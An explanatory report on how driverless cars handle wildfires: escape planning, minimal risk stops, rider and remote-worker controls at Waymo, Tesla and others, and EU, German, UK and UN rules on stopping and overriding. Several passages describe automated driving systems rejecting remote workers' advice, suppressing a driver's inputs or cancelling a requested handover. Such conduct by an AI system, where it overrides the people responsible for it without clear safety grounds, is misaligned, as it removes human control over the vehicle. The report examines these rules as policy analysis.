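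The computer updates the distances on the way, but not the ranking. In a wildfire the ranking would have to change too, because a grass shoulder that is the second-best place to stop at noon may be the worst ten minutes later. The patent lets the computer reject end points with hazards on them, such as roadworks, pedestrians or stopped vehicles, and identify some of these hazards from a map. Engineers could easily add fire to that list, but the computer would also need to estimate whether a fire that has not yet reached the end point will do so while the car is waiting there.

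According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues proposed in 2021 ranking minimal risk conditions, the stopped states a car can end up in, by how restrictive they are. Whether one is acceptable depends on how often cars end up in it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the stop. Stopping on the shoulder may be acceptable if a technician arrives in 20 minutes, but not if a closed road keeps everyone away all night.

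For driving on to count as the safest option, the computer has to check the whole route as well as its end. At each point on the road it can compare two times:

**Margin** = time when the danger is likely to reach that point − time when the car would pass it

Whether a route is safe depends on the smallest margin anywhere along it. The canyon taxi from the earlier example needs two minutes to recognise the fire and one to turn round, then drives at 30 km/h, so it would pass a point three kilometres down the road after nine minutes. If a new fire will reach that point in seven minutes, the margin is minus two minutes, and the taxi should not set out for town even though the town is safe. Recognising the fire immediately would save two minutes, but the taxi would then reach that point at the same time as the fire.

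The computer could apply the stay-or-move formula to staying and to each route that passes this test. It would also need permission to choose a plan with no final stopping place, such as driving four kilometres down the valley and then deciding again. The patent does not allow for that, because every manoeuvre on its list ends in a minimal risk condition. The computer should also reject any route the battery lacks the charge for, and change plans only for a clear improvement. Otherwise, the car might keep turning back and forth between two similar choices.

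When every route fails the test, the car should look for the least dangerous ground within reach, such as a bare car park, and drive there while it still can.

### Getting there

A good plan is useless if the car passes the only turning place before the software finishes it. To avoid this, AESOP keeps several escapes open at once. If the slow language model may need *K* time steps to answer, all the escape plans must share the same first *K* actions. This usually makes the robot slow down, and on the canyon road it might slow the taxi before it reaches the last wide bend.

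In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. The success rate was 23% with a planner that did not allow for the model's delay in answering, and 15% with one that began planning only after the alarm. But the simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, whereas Sinha and colleagues measured 19 seconds for the best language model. A car at 30 km/h covers nearly 160 metres in 19 seconds.

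To save time in an emergency, FORTRESS uses a vision-language model during normal operation to find places that match a general description, such as an empty roof for a drone or a vacant shoulder for a car, and stores their positions. In tests with a drone, finding these places took about six seconds, but planning a path after an alarm took only about 1.3 seconds.

The planner judges each path by its most dangerous point and chooses the path where that point is least dangerous. This is more cautious than minimising expected harm, and the planner could choose a long detour through moderate smoke over a quick drive past one hot spot. Ganai and colleagues left moving goals, such as a gap in a lane of traffic, for future work, and they did not cover robots already in contact with the danger. A car escaping a wildfire might face both problems.

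The closest test of whether to stay or move comes from boats. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, gave vision-language models a harbour view with several numbered paths drawn on the water. Each model could pick a path or hold the boat's position. At least 11 people judged the choices in each of 40 scenes. They found the best model's choice acceptable in 68% of scenes, while always holding position was acceptable in 45%.

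Ten of the scenes involved a fire. In a simulation at about walking speed or less, the chosen paths took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire in a minute. The best path took it 19.5 metres further away, and the worst brought it almost a metre closer. The average is encouraging, but the sample is small and the gain is too small to save anyone from a wildfire.

Christensen and colleagues also found that the models were better at interpreting the scenes than at choosing paths, and they regard this gap as a key remaining obstacle. The gap would probably be wider on a road, where a car has fewer directions to choose from and has to avoid other drivers.

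### Leaving a stop that has become unsafe

Kröger and Brettin study what happens after a minimal risk manoeuvre has stopped the car, which most research on these manoeuvres does not cover. They collected nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned driverless car might stop, and worked through a remote operator's decisions for five of them. The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities.

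Each choice has its own risk. A faulty car might swerve into a faster lane while trying to reach the shoulder, or the operator might lose the connection halfway and leave the car in a worse position. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may sometimes have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Their evidence comes from two brainstorming sessions with no more than eight experts, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often.

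Their list of reasons includes flooding, landslides and fog, but not wildfire. A stopped car is usually allowed to leave once the cause of the stop has gone. That condition also works badly in a fire, because thicker smoke is a reason both to keep the car still and to get the passengers out. The software therefore needs another condition that lets the car leave when staying has become clearly more dangerous than driving in poor conditions.

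The car would then need a slower way of driving. Kröger and Brettin mention earlier proposals for restricted operational design domains (ODDs), in which a car with limited abilities keeps driving under tighter restrictions. In smoke, the main restriction would be on speed. The table shows the highest speed at which a car could stop within its sensors' range, if it takes one second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

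| Clear distance ahead | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 33 km/h |
| 5 m | 13 km/h |
| 2 m | 6 km/h |

These speeds apply only if whatever is ahead is standing still, and are too high if another car is coming the other way. With two metres of visibility, roughly the worst near the hospital in Paradise, the car would move at walking pace. That might be fast enough to leave a burning verge, but not to outrun the fire.

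Kröger and Brettin also suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where its only possible stops are unacceptable. That could mean no driverless taxis on narrow canyon roads in the fire season. The rule is sensible for sightseeing trips, but it would be hard on a resident who cannot drive and needs to leave.

### Waking a parked car

A parked car has to complete several extra steps before it can escape, and none of the systems above includes them. The first difficulty is watching for danger without draining the battery. If the driving computer and sensors used one kilowatt, they would empty a 75 kWh battery in about three days. A small radio receiver using 0.05 watts would use less than half a kilowatt-hour a year. So a practical design would leave only the receiver on, and wake the rest of the car when a warning arrived for its area or a linked smoke alarm went off in the house.

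Once switched on, the car would have to check whether any person or animal was inside, including a small child, and whether the people were wearing seat belts. It would need to check for people close to the car or underneath it, where its main sensors may have a poor view. It would also have to detect a charging cable or a closed garage door. A car with a petrol engine should not start in a closed garage, because the exhaust could poison the people it was meant to rescue. Satellite positioning often fails indoors, so the car might not be able to confirm its location until it was outside.

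A car should need separate permissions to wake up and to drive away, because waking up is almost harmless. Once awake, it can sound its horn, flash its lights and keep calling the owner's phone. Alerting the parent asleep in the house at the edge of the forest may be the most valuable thing the car can do, since it could save both the parent and the child in the back seat.

Driving off is much riskier. The owner might agree in advance to let an empty car move from the garage to the driveway during a fire warning, if the door is open and the way is clear. But if the car takes a four-year-old away alone, an adult has to be waiting at the destination. The car should first try to reach the parent, then a remote worker who can look into the cabin and call the fire service.

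### Warnings from outside the car

An official warning can reach a car long before its sensors detect the danger. US agencies can send emergency alerts in a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol, which can include the type of danger, its urgency, an expiry time and the affected area as a shape on a map. A fleet's computers can easily check which cars are inside that shape. Deciding what those cars should do is harder, because an evacuation order may not include a route that software can follow. A road may also be closed to people entering the area but open to those leaving it, and a "closed" label wouldn't show the difference.

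Fire maps can quickly go out of date. Some weather satellites scan for fires every few minutes, but each data point covers an area about two kilometres across. Others show much finer detail but pass over only a few times a day. In the Camp Fire, embers travelled at about 200 metres a minute, so a map 20 minutes old could be wrong by four kilometres. The software should enlarge the danger area as the map gets older, but enlarging it too much may rule out the only safe road.

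A place can be dangerous even if no warning has been issued. In the Palisades fire, the evacuation order came about 45 minutes after police told drivers to abandon their cars. Driverless cars could fill some of this gap by sharing what they detect, so that when one car detects smoke, the cars behind it take another route. Staff would still need to check these reports, because one false report could send the whole fleet onto the same road.

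All of this depends on a mobile network, which a fire can knock out by burning phone masts or cutting off their power. Kröger and Brettin list a lost radio connection as one reason for a minimal risk manoeuvre. That is reasonable on a normal day, because nobody can help a car they cannot reach, but in a wildfire it could stop one car after another where coverage ends.

A car that is already escaping should keep going if it loses its connection, as long as its sensors and controls still work. To do that, it must carry a map of roads and refuges, the latest warnings with their times, and a model small enough to run on board. It also needs instructions sent in advance, such as which refuge to use if the main road is blocked. Both the car and the fleet's computers should check the digital signature on every warning, because a forged evacuation order could send hundreds of cars into the path of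 a fire.

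## Who can give a driverless car orders today?

Passengers can tell a driverless taxi to stop or to go somewhere else, but they can't drive it. Remote workers mostly give advice, which the software may reject. A police officer or firefighter can keep a stopped car from moving off, but may need the company's permission to drive it. The company can end a trip or redirect the whole fleet, and it designs the controls that everybody else uses.

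California's regulator requires Waymo to file a Passenger Safety Plan explaining how the company protects its riders. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the January 2026 version and describes most of the controls in the company's cars.

### What occupants can order

A Waymo rider who wants to get out early can press "Pull over" on the cabin screen or in the phone app. The car announces that it is looking for a safe spot, and the rider can still cancel. The software weighs open kerb space, nearby road users, parking law and the risk of causing congestion, as it does when seeking a minimal risk condition (MRC). According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a support worker may then call to check that everything is all right.

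The rider can order the car to stop this way, but doesn't decide where or how soon it stops. The factors Waymo names don't include fire or rising water. On the canyon road, the car might stop on a patch of dry grass because the patch is empty.

Riders can also order the car to move in two ways. They can change the destination during the ride, and at the drop-off point they can press "Pull ahead" to send the car to the next place where it may stop. The most useful order for the two passengers in the canyon would be to change the destination to the town in the valley. But the software would still choose the route, and it would have no way to detect that the passengers were fleeing a fire.

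For anything else, the rider has to ask a person. Any passenger can press the support button in the cabin, and the app can dial 911, the US emergency number. Waymo says its staff usually answer calls within 60 seconds, during which a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 1.7 kilometres.

Passengers may also have too little information to know what to ask for. A reporter for 9to5Google was in a Waymo that stopped in the middle of a road for about 30 seconds while drivers behind it honked. The screens showed that the car had stopped, but not why.

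A Waymo's doors stay locked when it stops. A passenger has to pull the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. The locks keep strangers out, but a passenger who pulls once in a panic may think they are locked in. Waymo's safety plan doesn't explain what happens if a passenger pulls the handle while the car is moving.

A Waymo car will not drive itself while a door is open, according to the company's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025). Opening a door therefore orders a stationary car to stay put, and the software can't override that order. Min (2026), in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, reports that Waymo pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. In an evacuation, if people fled a burning road on foot and left a door open, their empty car could not clear the lane.

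### Cars with and without a steering wheel

Waymo's Jaguars and its newer Ojai vans have a steering wheel and pedals, but riders may not use them. A rider who tampers with the controls could lose the trip or their account, and Waymo may tell the police. In the Jaguar, the gear selector, parking brake and power button do not respond to a person while the automated driving system (ADS) is on. The "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel only start a call with Waymo's staff. Even a skilled driver in the front seat would therefore need Waymo's agreement to take over.

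Tesla began its robotaxi service with ordinary Model Y cars, which have a steering wheel and pedals. According to Legal Examiner's *Are Tesla Robotaxis Coming to Texas?*, Tesla's two-seat Cybercab had neither when Elon Musk unveiled it in 2024. Zoox has Toyota test cars with normal controls, and Zoox (2025) tells emergency crews that a red button on the dashboard returns those cars to manual driving. The same button would be useless in Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

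Tesla and Zoox also let riders end a trip early or speak to staff from inside the car. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go cars still have a steering wheel, but passengers sit in the back, where they can call staff for help. None of these services lets passengers take over the driving.

A physical button may be easier to find in an emergency than an option on a screen. MOIA, a German company, puts a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seats in its test vehicles, which still carry safety drivers. But MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* describes the button as a way to call the control centre. A passenger who presses it as the car approaches a flooded road might expect the car to brake, but the button only starts a call.

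### When riders could not get what they asked for

Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* describes a group of women in a stopped Waymo while traffic passed and drivers honked. The screen displayed instructions to get out, while a recorded voice warned of each approaching vehicle. One of the women, Navarro, said the car would not move or let them out. When they asked a support worker to move it, the worker replied, "we don't have a way to just physically move the cars."

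Waymo gave a different account in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*. It said the riders had pressed "Pull over", the car had stopped beside a pavement on a 30 mph road, and they could have left at any time. One rider said the doors opened only after she threatened to criticise the service on social media, according to InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo*. Waymo denied that its staff had unlocked the doors.

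If Waymo is right, the car obeyed a stop order and the doors worked. The riders then wanted the car to move, but the worker on the line could not make it do so. Working doors are little help to riders who don't know how to open them or are afraid to step into traffic.

IBTimes UK reports the opposite failure in Phoenix, where a Waymo circled a car park and its passenger could not get out. An order to stop would have solved the problem at almost no risk.

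Riders who feel threatened often want the car to keep moving. TechSpot describes a passenger named Stephanie whose Waymo was followed by another car, and reports that some users want more control over the route in such situations. Riders can change the destination, but pulling over might help the pursuer. According to an older Waymo help page, in a security emergency the car may stay stopped until the police arrive.

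Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* gives two reasons for limiting riders' control: they might order something illegal, and dispatchers can't send police to a moving vehicle. The second reason is weak for a robotaxi, because the company can track the car and could direct it to a police station.

### Remote workers advise, and occasionally drive

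A remote assistant only advises the ADS, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car in real time. A Waymo assistant might check whether the cabin is clean, suggest a way round an obstacle or help the car make a multi-point turn. The car on Interstate 280 needed help with a multi-point turn.

Waymo's remote assistants answer requests from the ADS, usually within seconds, and the ADS resolves most of them itself before an answer arrives. The assistants do not watch particular cars for trouble, so if a car has not recognised a fire, its passengers have to call Rider Support, a separate team, which can pass the problem to specialists in emergencies.

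In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers. His office published the replies in a file that begins with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless truck company Aurora. Aurora's remote workers can only give advice, and its trucks should pull off the road safely if nobody replies.

Tesla gives its workers more power. According to its letter in the same file as Interiano's, they can lock or unlock the doors, restart the system, change the destination and move the car a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort they can drive it directly at up to 10 mph, but only starting from a standstill and only if the ADS grants access.

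Waymo's letter describes a much narrower tool, for moving a stopped car from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. A specialist can make the car move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. When Waymo wrote to the senator, it had never used the tool outside training. A kilometre takes about 19 minutes at that speed, compared with nearly four at 10 mph. Tesla's method might therefore get a car past a small grass fire, but neither company designed its tool for a long escape.

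Remote driving has a serious weakness when the remote driver takes the car somewhere its own software cannot drive. In an example from Brettin and colleagues, a remote driver is guiding a car through roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD) when the connection fails. The driver can no longer steer, and the ADS may be unable to perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. The same could happen to a car being driven remotely through smoke.

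### Staffing and delay

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, or roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half the assistants were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The specialists who handle crashes and deal with the police all work in the United States.

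Waymo reports a typical one-way message delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. These figures exclude the time it takes to find a free worker and for that worker to look at the scene and answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticizes the delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and reports worst-case delays of 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company. But no federal standard limits the delay for remote assistance, and a fraction of a second matters far less when the ADS is still driving. For a car near a wildfire, waiting ten minutes for a worker would be much more dangerous than an extra tenth of a second of connection delay.

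All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their workers intervene. Waymo said the figures were commercially sensitive and that requests per mile had fallen as its software improved. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether 70 workers are plenty or barely enough.

### When the car rejects advice

A remote assistant's suggestion is not binding. In one example from Waymo, a worker proposed a route, but the ADS detected a cyclist about to cross that route and waited until the way was clear. May Mobility's software can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. These checks protect people near the car, since the worker may have missed something or be looking at a slightly old image.

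It also means that a worker who is right may be unable to get the car to move. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order. He speculates that the cars may have rejected all of the workers' suggestions during the San Francisco blackout, though Waymo later blamed a backlog of requests instead. The problem could still easily arise on a burning road, where every way out might break one of the software's ordinary rules.

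A car that can reject advice may still follow bad advice. Markey's office points to the Waymo that passed a school bus after a worker gave it wrong information. The software may have been checking mainly for a collision, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anything.

### How a queue forms

A queue forms when cars send requests faster than workers can answer them. In an invented example, 70 workers each take one minute per request, so together they answer 70 a minute. On a normal evening the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, and few cars wait long. Then a power cut raises that to 100 a minute for 20 minutes.

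| Minutes after the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| 10 | 300 | About 4 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | About 9 minutes |
| 35 | 300 | About 4 minutes |
| 50 | 0 | Almost none |

The queue grows by 30 requests a minute during the surge. Afterwards it shrinks by only 20 a minute, so cars are still waiting half an hour after requests return to normal. If the scenes were more confusing and each answer took two minutes, the workers could answer only 35 requests a minute, and the queue would grow even on a normal evening.

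If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, a car beside a fire could wait behind hundreds of cars that need help with dark traffic lights. Smith has observed poor systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests, and warns that they can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. Waymo matches each request to a worker with the right training, but only some of its workers can handle emergencies.

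Zoox tracks how busy its workers are. If necessary, it brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

### Police officers and firefighters

An officer can try to direct a driverless car the same way as any other vehicle. Waymo designs its cars to follow the usual hand signals and to pull over when a police vehicle behind them flashes its lights. The car should then stay there until the traffic stop ends.

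Police say that driverless cars respond to them inconsistently. For *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), PERF, a US policing organisation, interviewed officials in four cities where Waymo operates. Nicole Jones, a deputy police chief in San Francisco, said that a Waymo had stopped for a motorcycle officer and then driven round him into a motorcade. In Austin, Lieutenant William White said that driverless cars freeze when police close streets, and that getting someone to move them can take a long time. The officials still thought the cars were no more dangerous to the public than human drivers.

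If signals fail, the most reliable way to order the car to stop is to open a door. A Waymo also won't drive itself while it is in Park, but an officer can't select Park until the automated driving system (ADS) is off. Waymo can unlock the doors remotely, and its guide tells crews to break a window if they need to get in immediately.

To take over a car, an officer must call Waymo by ringing its emergency hotline, scanning a code on the window or pressing one of the buttons on the steering wheel. Waymo's staff may check the officer's identity before they authorise manual mode, and the officer can confirm that it is on by trying to shift gear. Staff can be slow to answer the hotline, as the blackout showed. If nobody can reach Waymo, its guide allows crews to move the car by other means, although this will probably damage the sensors.

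Tesla has a procedure for moving a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, from SchwarzTech, quotes instructions for uniformed responders to show a badge or official identification to a camera on the side of the car. A Tesla worker then checks the identification and unlocks the on-board controls. That seems workable at a roadside crash, but thick smoke could hide the badge, and a failed network would prevent the check.

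Responders can also ask companies to geofence an area, which means keeping their cars out of it. Austin's dispatch system automatically emails the companies about serious fires. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* tells callers to give their name, agency, badge number and phone number, along with the reason for the closure and its latitude and longitude. A dispatcher can supply those details more easily than a firefighter beside a moving fire.

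Every company has its own procedure. The Texas Department of Public Safety's web page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 separate plans for responders. Waymo has trained more than 11,500 first responders in California, but Jones told PERF that her officers would not remember 50 companies' training videos. Craig Valenzuela, a Los Angeles police commander, wanted one set of standards and a single call centre.

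### The operating company

The company can give orders to a single car or to all of them. Waymo can restrict driving by area, time or weather, and can quickly reroute its other cars when one meets an unexpected road closure. Nobody in the cabin can overrule these decisions.

Waymo can also end a trip against the passenger's wishes. If support staff learn of possible criminal behaviour in the car, they end the ride, the car pulls over at a safe place and the staff call 911. Benzinga reports that Waymo ended Sam Schwartz's ride in San Francisco, though he had done nothing wrong, after its staff learned of a planned protest. Waymo refunded the fare and told him to find another ride, but he had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who has difficulty walking long distances.

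Waymo had some reason for caution, because protesters in Los Angeles had burned several of its cars in the summer of 2025. But the same policy could leave passengers on foot near a wildfire.

When a car cannot continue, Waymo tells riders that its roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. In the canyon, the team would have to come up the road towards the fire, past everyone trying to leave.

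## What does the law require about stopping and overriding?

Most legal rules for driverless cars concern how the car stops. Few cover when a stopped car must leave or who may order it to. European Union law gives occupants a way to order the car to stop but no way to order it to move, and US federal safety standards require neither. California comes closest to a legal power to order cars to move. Since July 2026, its emergency officials have been able to require a company to send its cars out of an area.

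### How a car must stop in the European Union

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles deals with stopping in four clauses of Annex II:

- **Point 3.1.5:** a car that reaches the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn its operator, if it has one.
- **Point 5.1:** the car must come to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking into account the surrounding traffic and the road infrastructure. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, unless something has failed badly.
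- **Point 5.3:** the car may leave the resulting minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.
- **Point 6.3:** occupants must have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, and in an emergency a way to get out once the car is stationary.

If the canyon taxi were in Europe and smoke took it outside its ODD, it would have to stop, because point 3.1.5 makes no exception for fire. While still inside its ODD, it could have turned round, because point 3.1.3 requires the automated driving system (ADS) to anticipate leaving the ODD, and a legal U-turn inside it is ordinary driving. Someone would still have to choose the new destination, and the regulation gives that power to an operator, either on board or remote.

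Point 5.1 is harder to apply, because a fire is neither traffic nor road infrastructure. On a narrow reading, the taxi should pull onto the verge even if it is dry grass. The taxi should look for bare ground instead if "safest possible" is read broadly, to cover every danger to the people inside. The definitions support the narrow reading, since they describe the manoeuvre as minimising risks in traffic and the stopped state as reducing the risk of a crash. The broad reading relies on the general duty to put human life first. An approval authority could reasonably insist on the broad reading, but a manufacturer that had never considered fire would have a respectable defence.

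The manufacturer must also show that the car is free of unreasonable risk, compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations. This comparison concerns the overall level of risk, so a car that crashed much less often than human drivers could pass even if it handled every wildfire badly. For example, it might park and wait near flames when a human taxi driver would probably turn round.

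### When a stopped car may leave

Under point 5.3, whether a car may leave depends on why it stopped. The table shows how this rule applies to four cars on the same burning road.

| Why the car stopped | What must end before it may leave |
|---|---|
| Smoke took it outside its ODD | The smoke, or at least enough of it |
| A sensor failed | The fault |
| A passenger asked it to stop | Either the request or the danger behind it |
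| Traffic ahead stopped | Nothing, because this was not a minimal risk manoeuvre |

The regulation does not define the cause of a manoeuvre, so it is unclear when a car that stopped at its passengers' request near a fire may leave. If the request is the cause, the passengers can withdraw it when they see flames, and the car may leave after a check. They have to wait until the fire is out if the fire itself is the cause. The first reading is more sensible, but it has the odd result that a car stopped by its passengers could leave sooner than one that stopped itself ten metres further on.

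Until the cause is gone, an operator may request only the 6 km/h move to a better place nearby. At that speed, the canyon taxi could reach the gravel car park in three minutes, but it could not get out of the canyon because it would cover only 1.5 kilometres before the embers arrived.

A person can take over the car only if the manufacturer has provided for it. The car may have controls for maintenance, or for driving it after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it can go no faster than 6 km/h when driven with them. The person may be inside the car or walk nearby with a remote control, within ten metres and in sight of the car. In a wildfire, walking near the car would mean walking through smoke.

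A manufacturer that wants to allow faster manual driving must build a "dual mode" vehicle with a driver's seat. This car may switch between manual and automated driving only when it is stopped. In a fire, a driver in a moving dual-mode car would first have to get it to stop, and would then depend on it handing over control quickly.

### What occupants may ask for

Point 6.3 creates a fairly mild legal stop order. Occupants request the manoeuvre, but the ADS chooses the place under point 5.1, and the clause sets no time limit. A car could probably drive 300 metres past burning grass while looking for the safest place to stop and still comply, but ignoring the request altogether would probably break the rule, since the purpose of the request is to stop the vehicle. European law therefore already allows a car to delay carrying out a stop order, provided that it does stop.

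The rules on getting out are stronger. In an emergency, automatically operated doors must unlock when it is safe. Passengers must also be able to leave a stationary vehicle through a door or an emergency exit, and this requirement has no safety condition. The ADS may keep a powered door locked while lorries pass, but a passenger who insists on leaving must still have a way out.

The regulation does not specify who decides that there is an emergency. If only the ADS could decide, the clause would not protect passengers from a wildfire that the ADS had not recognised, which is when they would most need it. It makes more sense for the passenger's judgement to be enough.

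Occupants have no legal right to order the car to move or to take it over, but point 6.1 gives them a right to adequate information about safety hazards. A company that knew about a fire near the car would find it hard to argue that it didn't have to tell the occupants.

Point 2.1.1.2 of the regulation also forbids the ADS to put the lives of people outside the car below those of its occupants. The clause is one of the rules on avoiding collisions, so its main effect on an escaping taxi is that the taxi may not drive at a firefighter to save its passengers. The clause less clearly covers the 60 people stuck behind a stopped car in the earlier example, because the car would harm them by delaying them, not by hitting them.

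### What changed in March 2026

The European Commission's 2026 amendment, which concerns automated valet parking, did not change any of the four stopping clauses. Manufacturers may now sell cars with that feature in unlimited numbers, but other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

The amendment added a separate annex for valet parking, which expressly allows a car to leave a minimal risk condition if somebody switches it to manual mode and drives it. The general rules contain no such sentence, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that other cars have to wait. But it would be strange to read point 5.3 as forbidding a licensed driver to drive a working car away from a fire.

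The other rule requires a test showing that a person inside a moving car can use its controls to override the system or switch it off. The manufacturer decides what happens next, as the car then continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". A separate test covers a person stopping the feature from outside.

The parking feature's operating manual must also include strategies for unexpected incidents. A manufacturer could explain there what the car does if the parking building catches fire, although the amendment does not mention fire.

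### Germany and Britain

German law would help the canyon passengers more than the EU regulation would. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Its purpose is the greatest possible safety for the occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. That wording does not limit safety to avoiding crashes, so a stop on burning grass would be much harder to defend than under the EU regulation.

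The Act also requires a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule to stop, suggest possible manoeuvres to a human "technical supervisor" and send that person enough data to judge them. The supervisor may then approve one. On Interstate 280, a car built this way might have suggested turning round, and the supervisor could have let it follow the police escort. The car would still have had to identify that manoeuvre, and the supervisor would have had to answer quickly.

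The same Act requires the vehicle to refuse any manoeuvre prescribed by the supervisor that would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, and to put itself in a minimal risk condition instead. This duty applies to orders to move and assumes that stopping is the safe alternative, so it doesn't support a car that refuses to stop.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This general standard could in principle cover wildfires and floods, since a careful and competent driver would turn round before reaching a fire. But as in the EU, cars could meet the standard on average and still respond badly to a rare danger, unless the detailed rules require companies to show how their cars handle each such danger.

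### From the driver's control to the missing driver

Older law assumed that a human could overrule the car. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records a dispute over whether newer driver assistance systems broke the requirement that the driver be able to control the vehicle. Germany, a group of five other countries, and the carmakers' international association each proposed a text to settle it.

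The amendment that followed came into force in 2016. It accepts a system that influences how a vehicle is driven if the system meets UN technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment therefore does not require a system that meets those rules to let the driver override it.

A second amendment, Article 34 bis, has applied since 2022 and deals with cars that have no driver. The United Nations explained that it works by "deeming" the driver requirement to be satisfied, provided that the ADS complies with the technical and traffic laws of the country where it operates. The article does not require that anyone in the car be able to override the system, though a country may.

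Article 6 of the treaty still requires road users to promptly obey officials directing traffic, whose instructions take precedence over signs, signals and the ordinary rules of the road. For example, drivers may lawfully travel against the usual direction when officers turn a queue round on a closed highway. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its state traffic laws also require drivers to obey police directing traffic.

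### A rule that lets a car resist its driver

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on highways. The driver can normally override this Level 3 system by turning the wheel firmly enough or by braking harder than it does.

As an exception, paragraph 6.3.5 allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any of the controls if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. A driver who wakes suddenly and jerks the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane might find that the car barely turns.

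This is a precedent for a machine resisting a human. The exception covers any control, so it can apply to the brake, for example if sudden braking would put the car under a lorry close behind. But the exception is narrow. The danger must be a collision, it must be imminent, and the driver's own action must be causing it. The system must also detect the risk itself, and even then it doesn't have to suppress the input. Heat from a wildfire meets none of the first three conditions, so Regulation 157 would not let the car overrule a driver who wanted to stop beside a burning hillside, even though stopping there would be a bad decision.

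### The UN rules of June 2026

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a worldwide framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026. It has two parts because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU countries. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

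Neither applies to cars on the road yet. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the objection period for Regulation 185 runs until the end of January 2027. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the member parties object, according to the United Nations.

The framework relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) attributes this description to Japan's co-chair of the drafting group. This approach gives a good manufacturer freedom to plan for wildfires, but it also means that a bad stop in a fire breaks the rules only if the safety case should have covered it.

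#### When an occupant asks for control

The drafters distinguish features that rely on a person as the fallback from those that do not, such as a robotaxi's. SAE International notes that a car can have the second kind even when people are on board.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the text on requests for control in the autumn of 2026, within months of its adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They warned that readers could take the adopted wording to mean that the ADS must start handing over control whenever a user asks. Under their version, a fully driverless feature would start the handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive.

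The ADS would then gradually reduce its control as the user took over, and could increase it again if the car began to respond unsafely. If the user was not properly engaged when the time for the handover ran out, the ADS could cancel the handover and keep driving, but it would have to tell the user promptly that it had done so and why.

These proposals would extend the idea in Regulation 157 from a single dangerous movement to the whole handover. They seem right for a passenger who is drunk or half asleep. In a fire, though, the ADS might be assessing a frightened but capable adult, and smoke in the cabin could hide their face from the camera. The proposals also cover only takeovers, so they would not help a passenger who wants a car without controls to turn round.

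#### Pedals that do nothing

The 2025 draft of the rules already had a provision on the "suppression of controls", which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the subjects of proposed changes. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to fit automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. One set of braking amendments lets manufacturers disable the braking controls while an ADS feature is active, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

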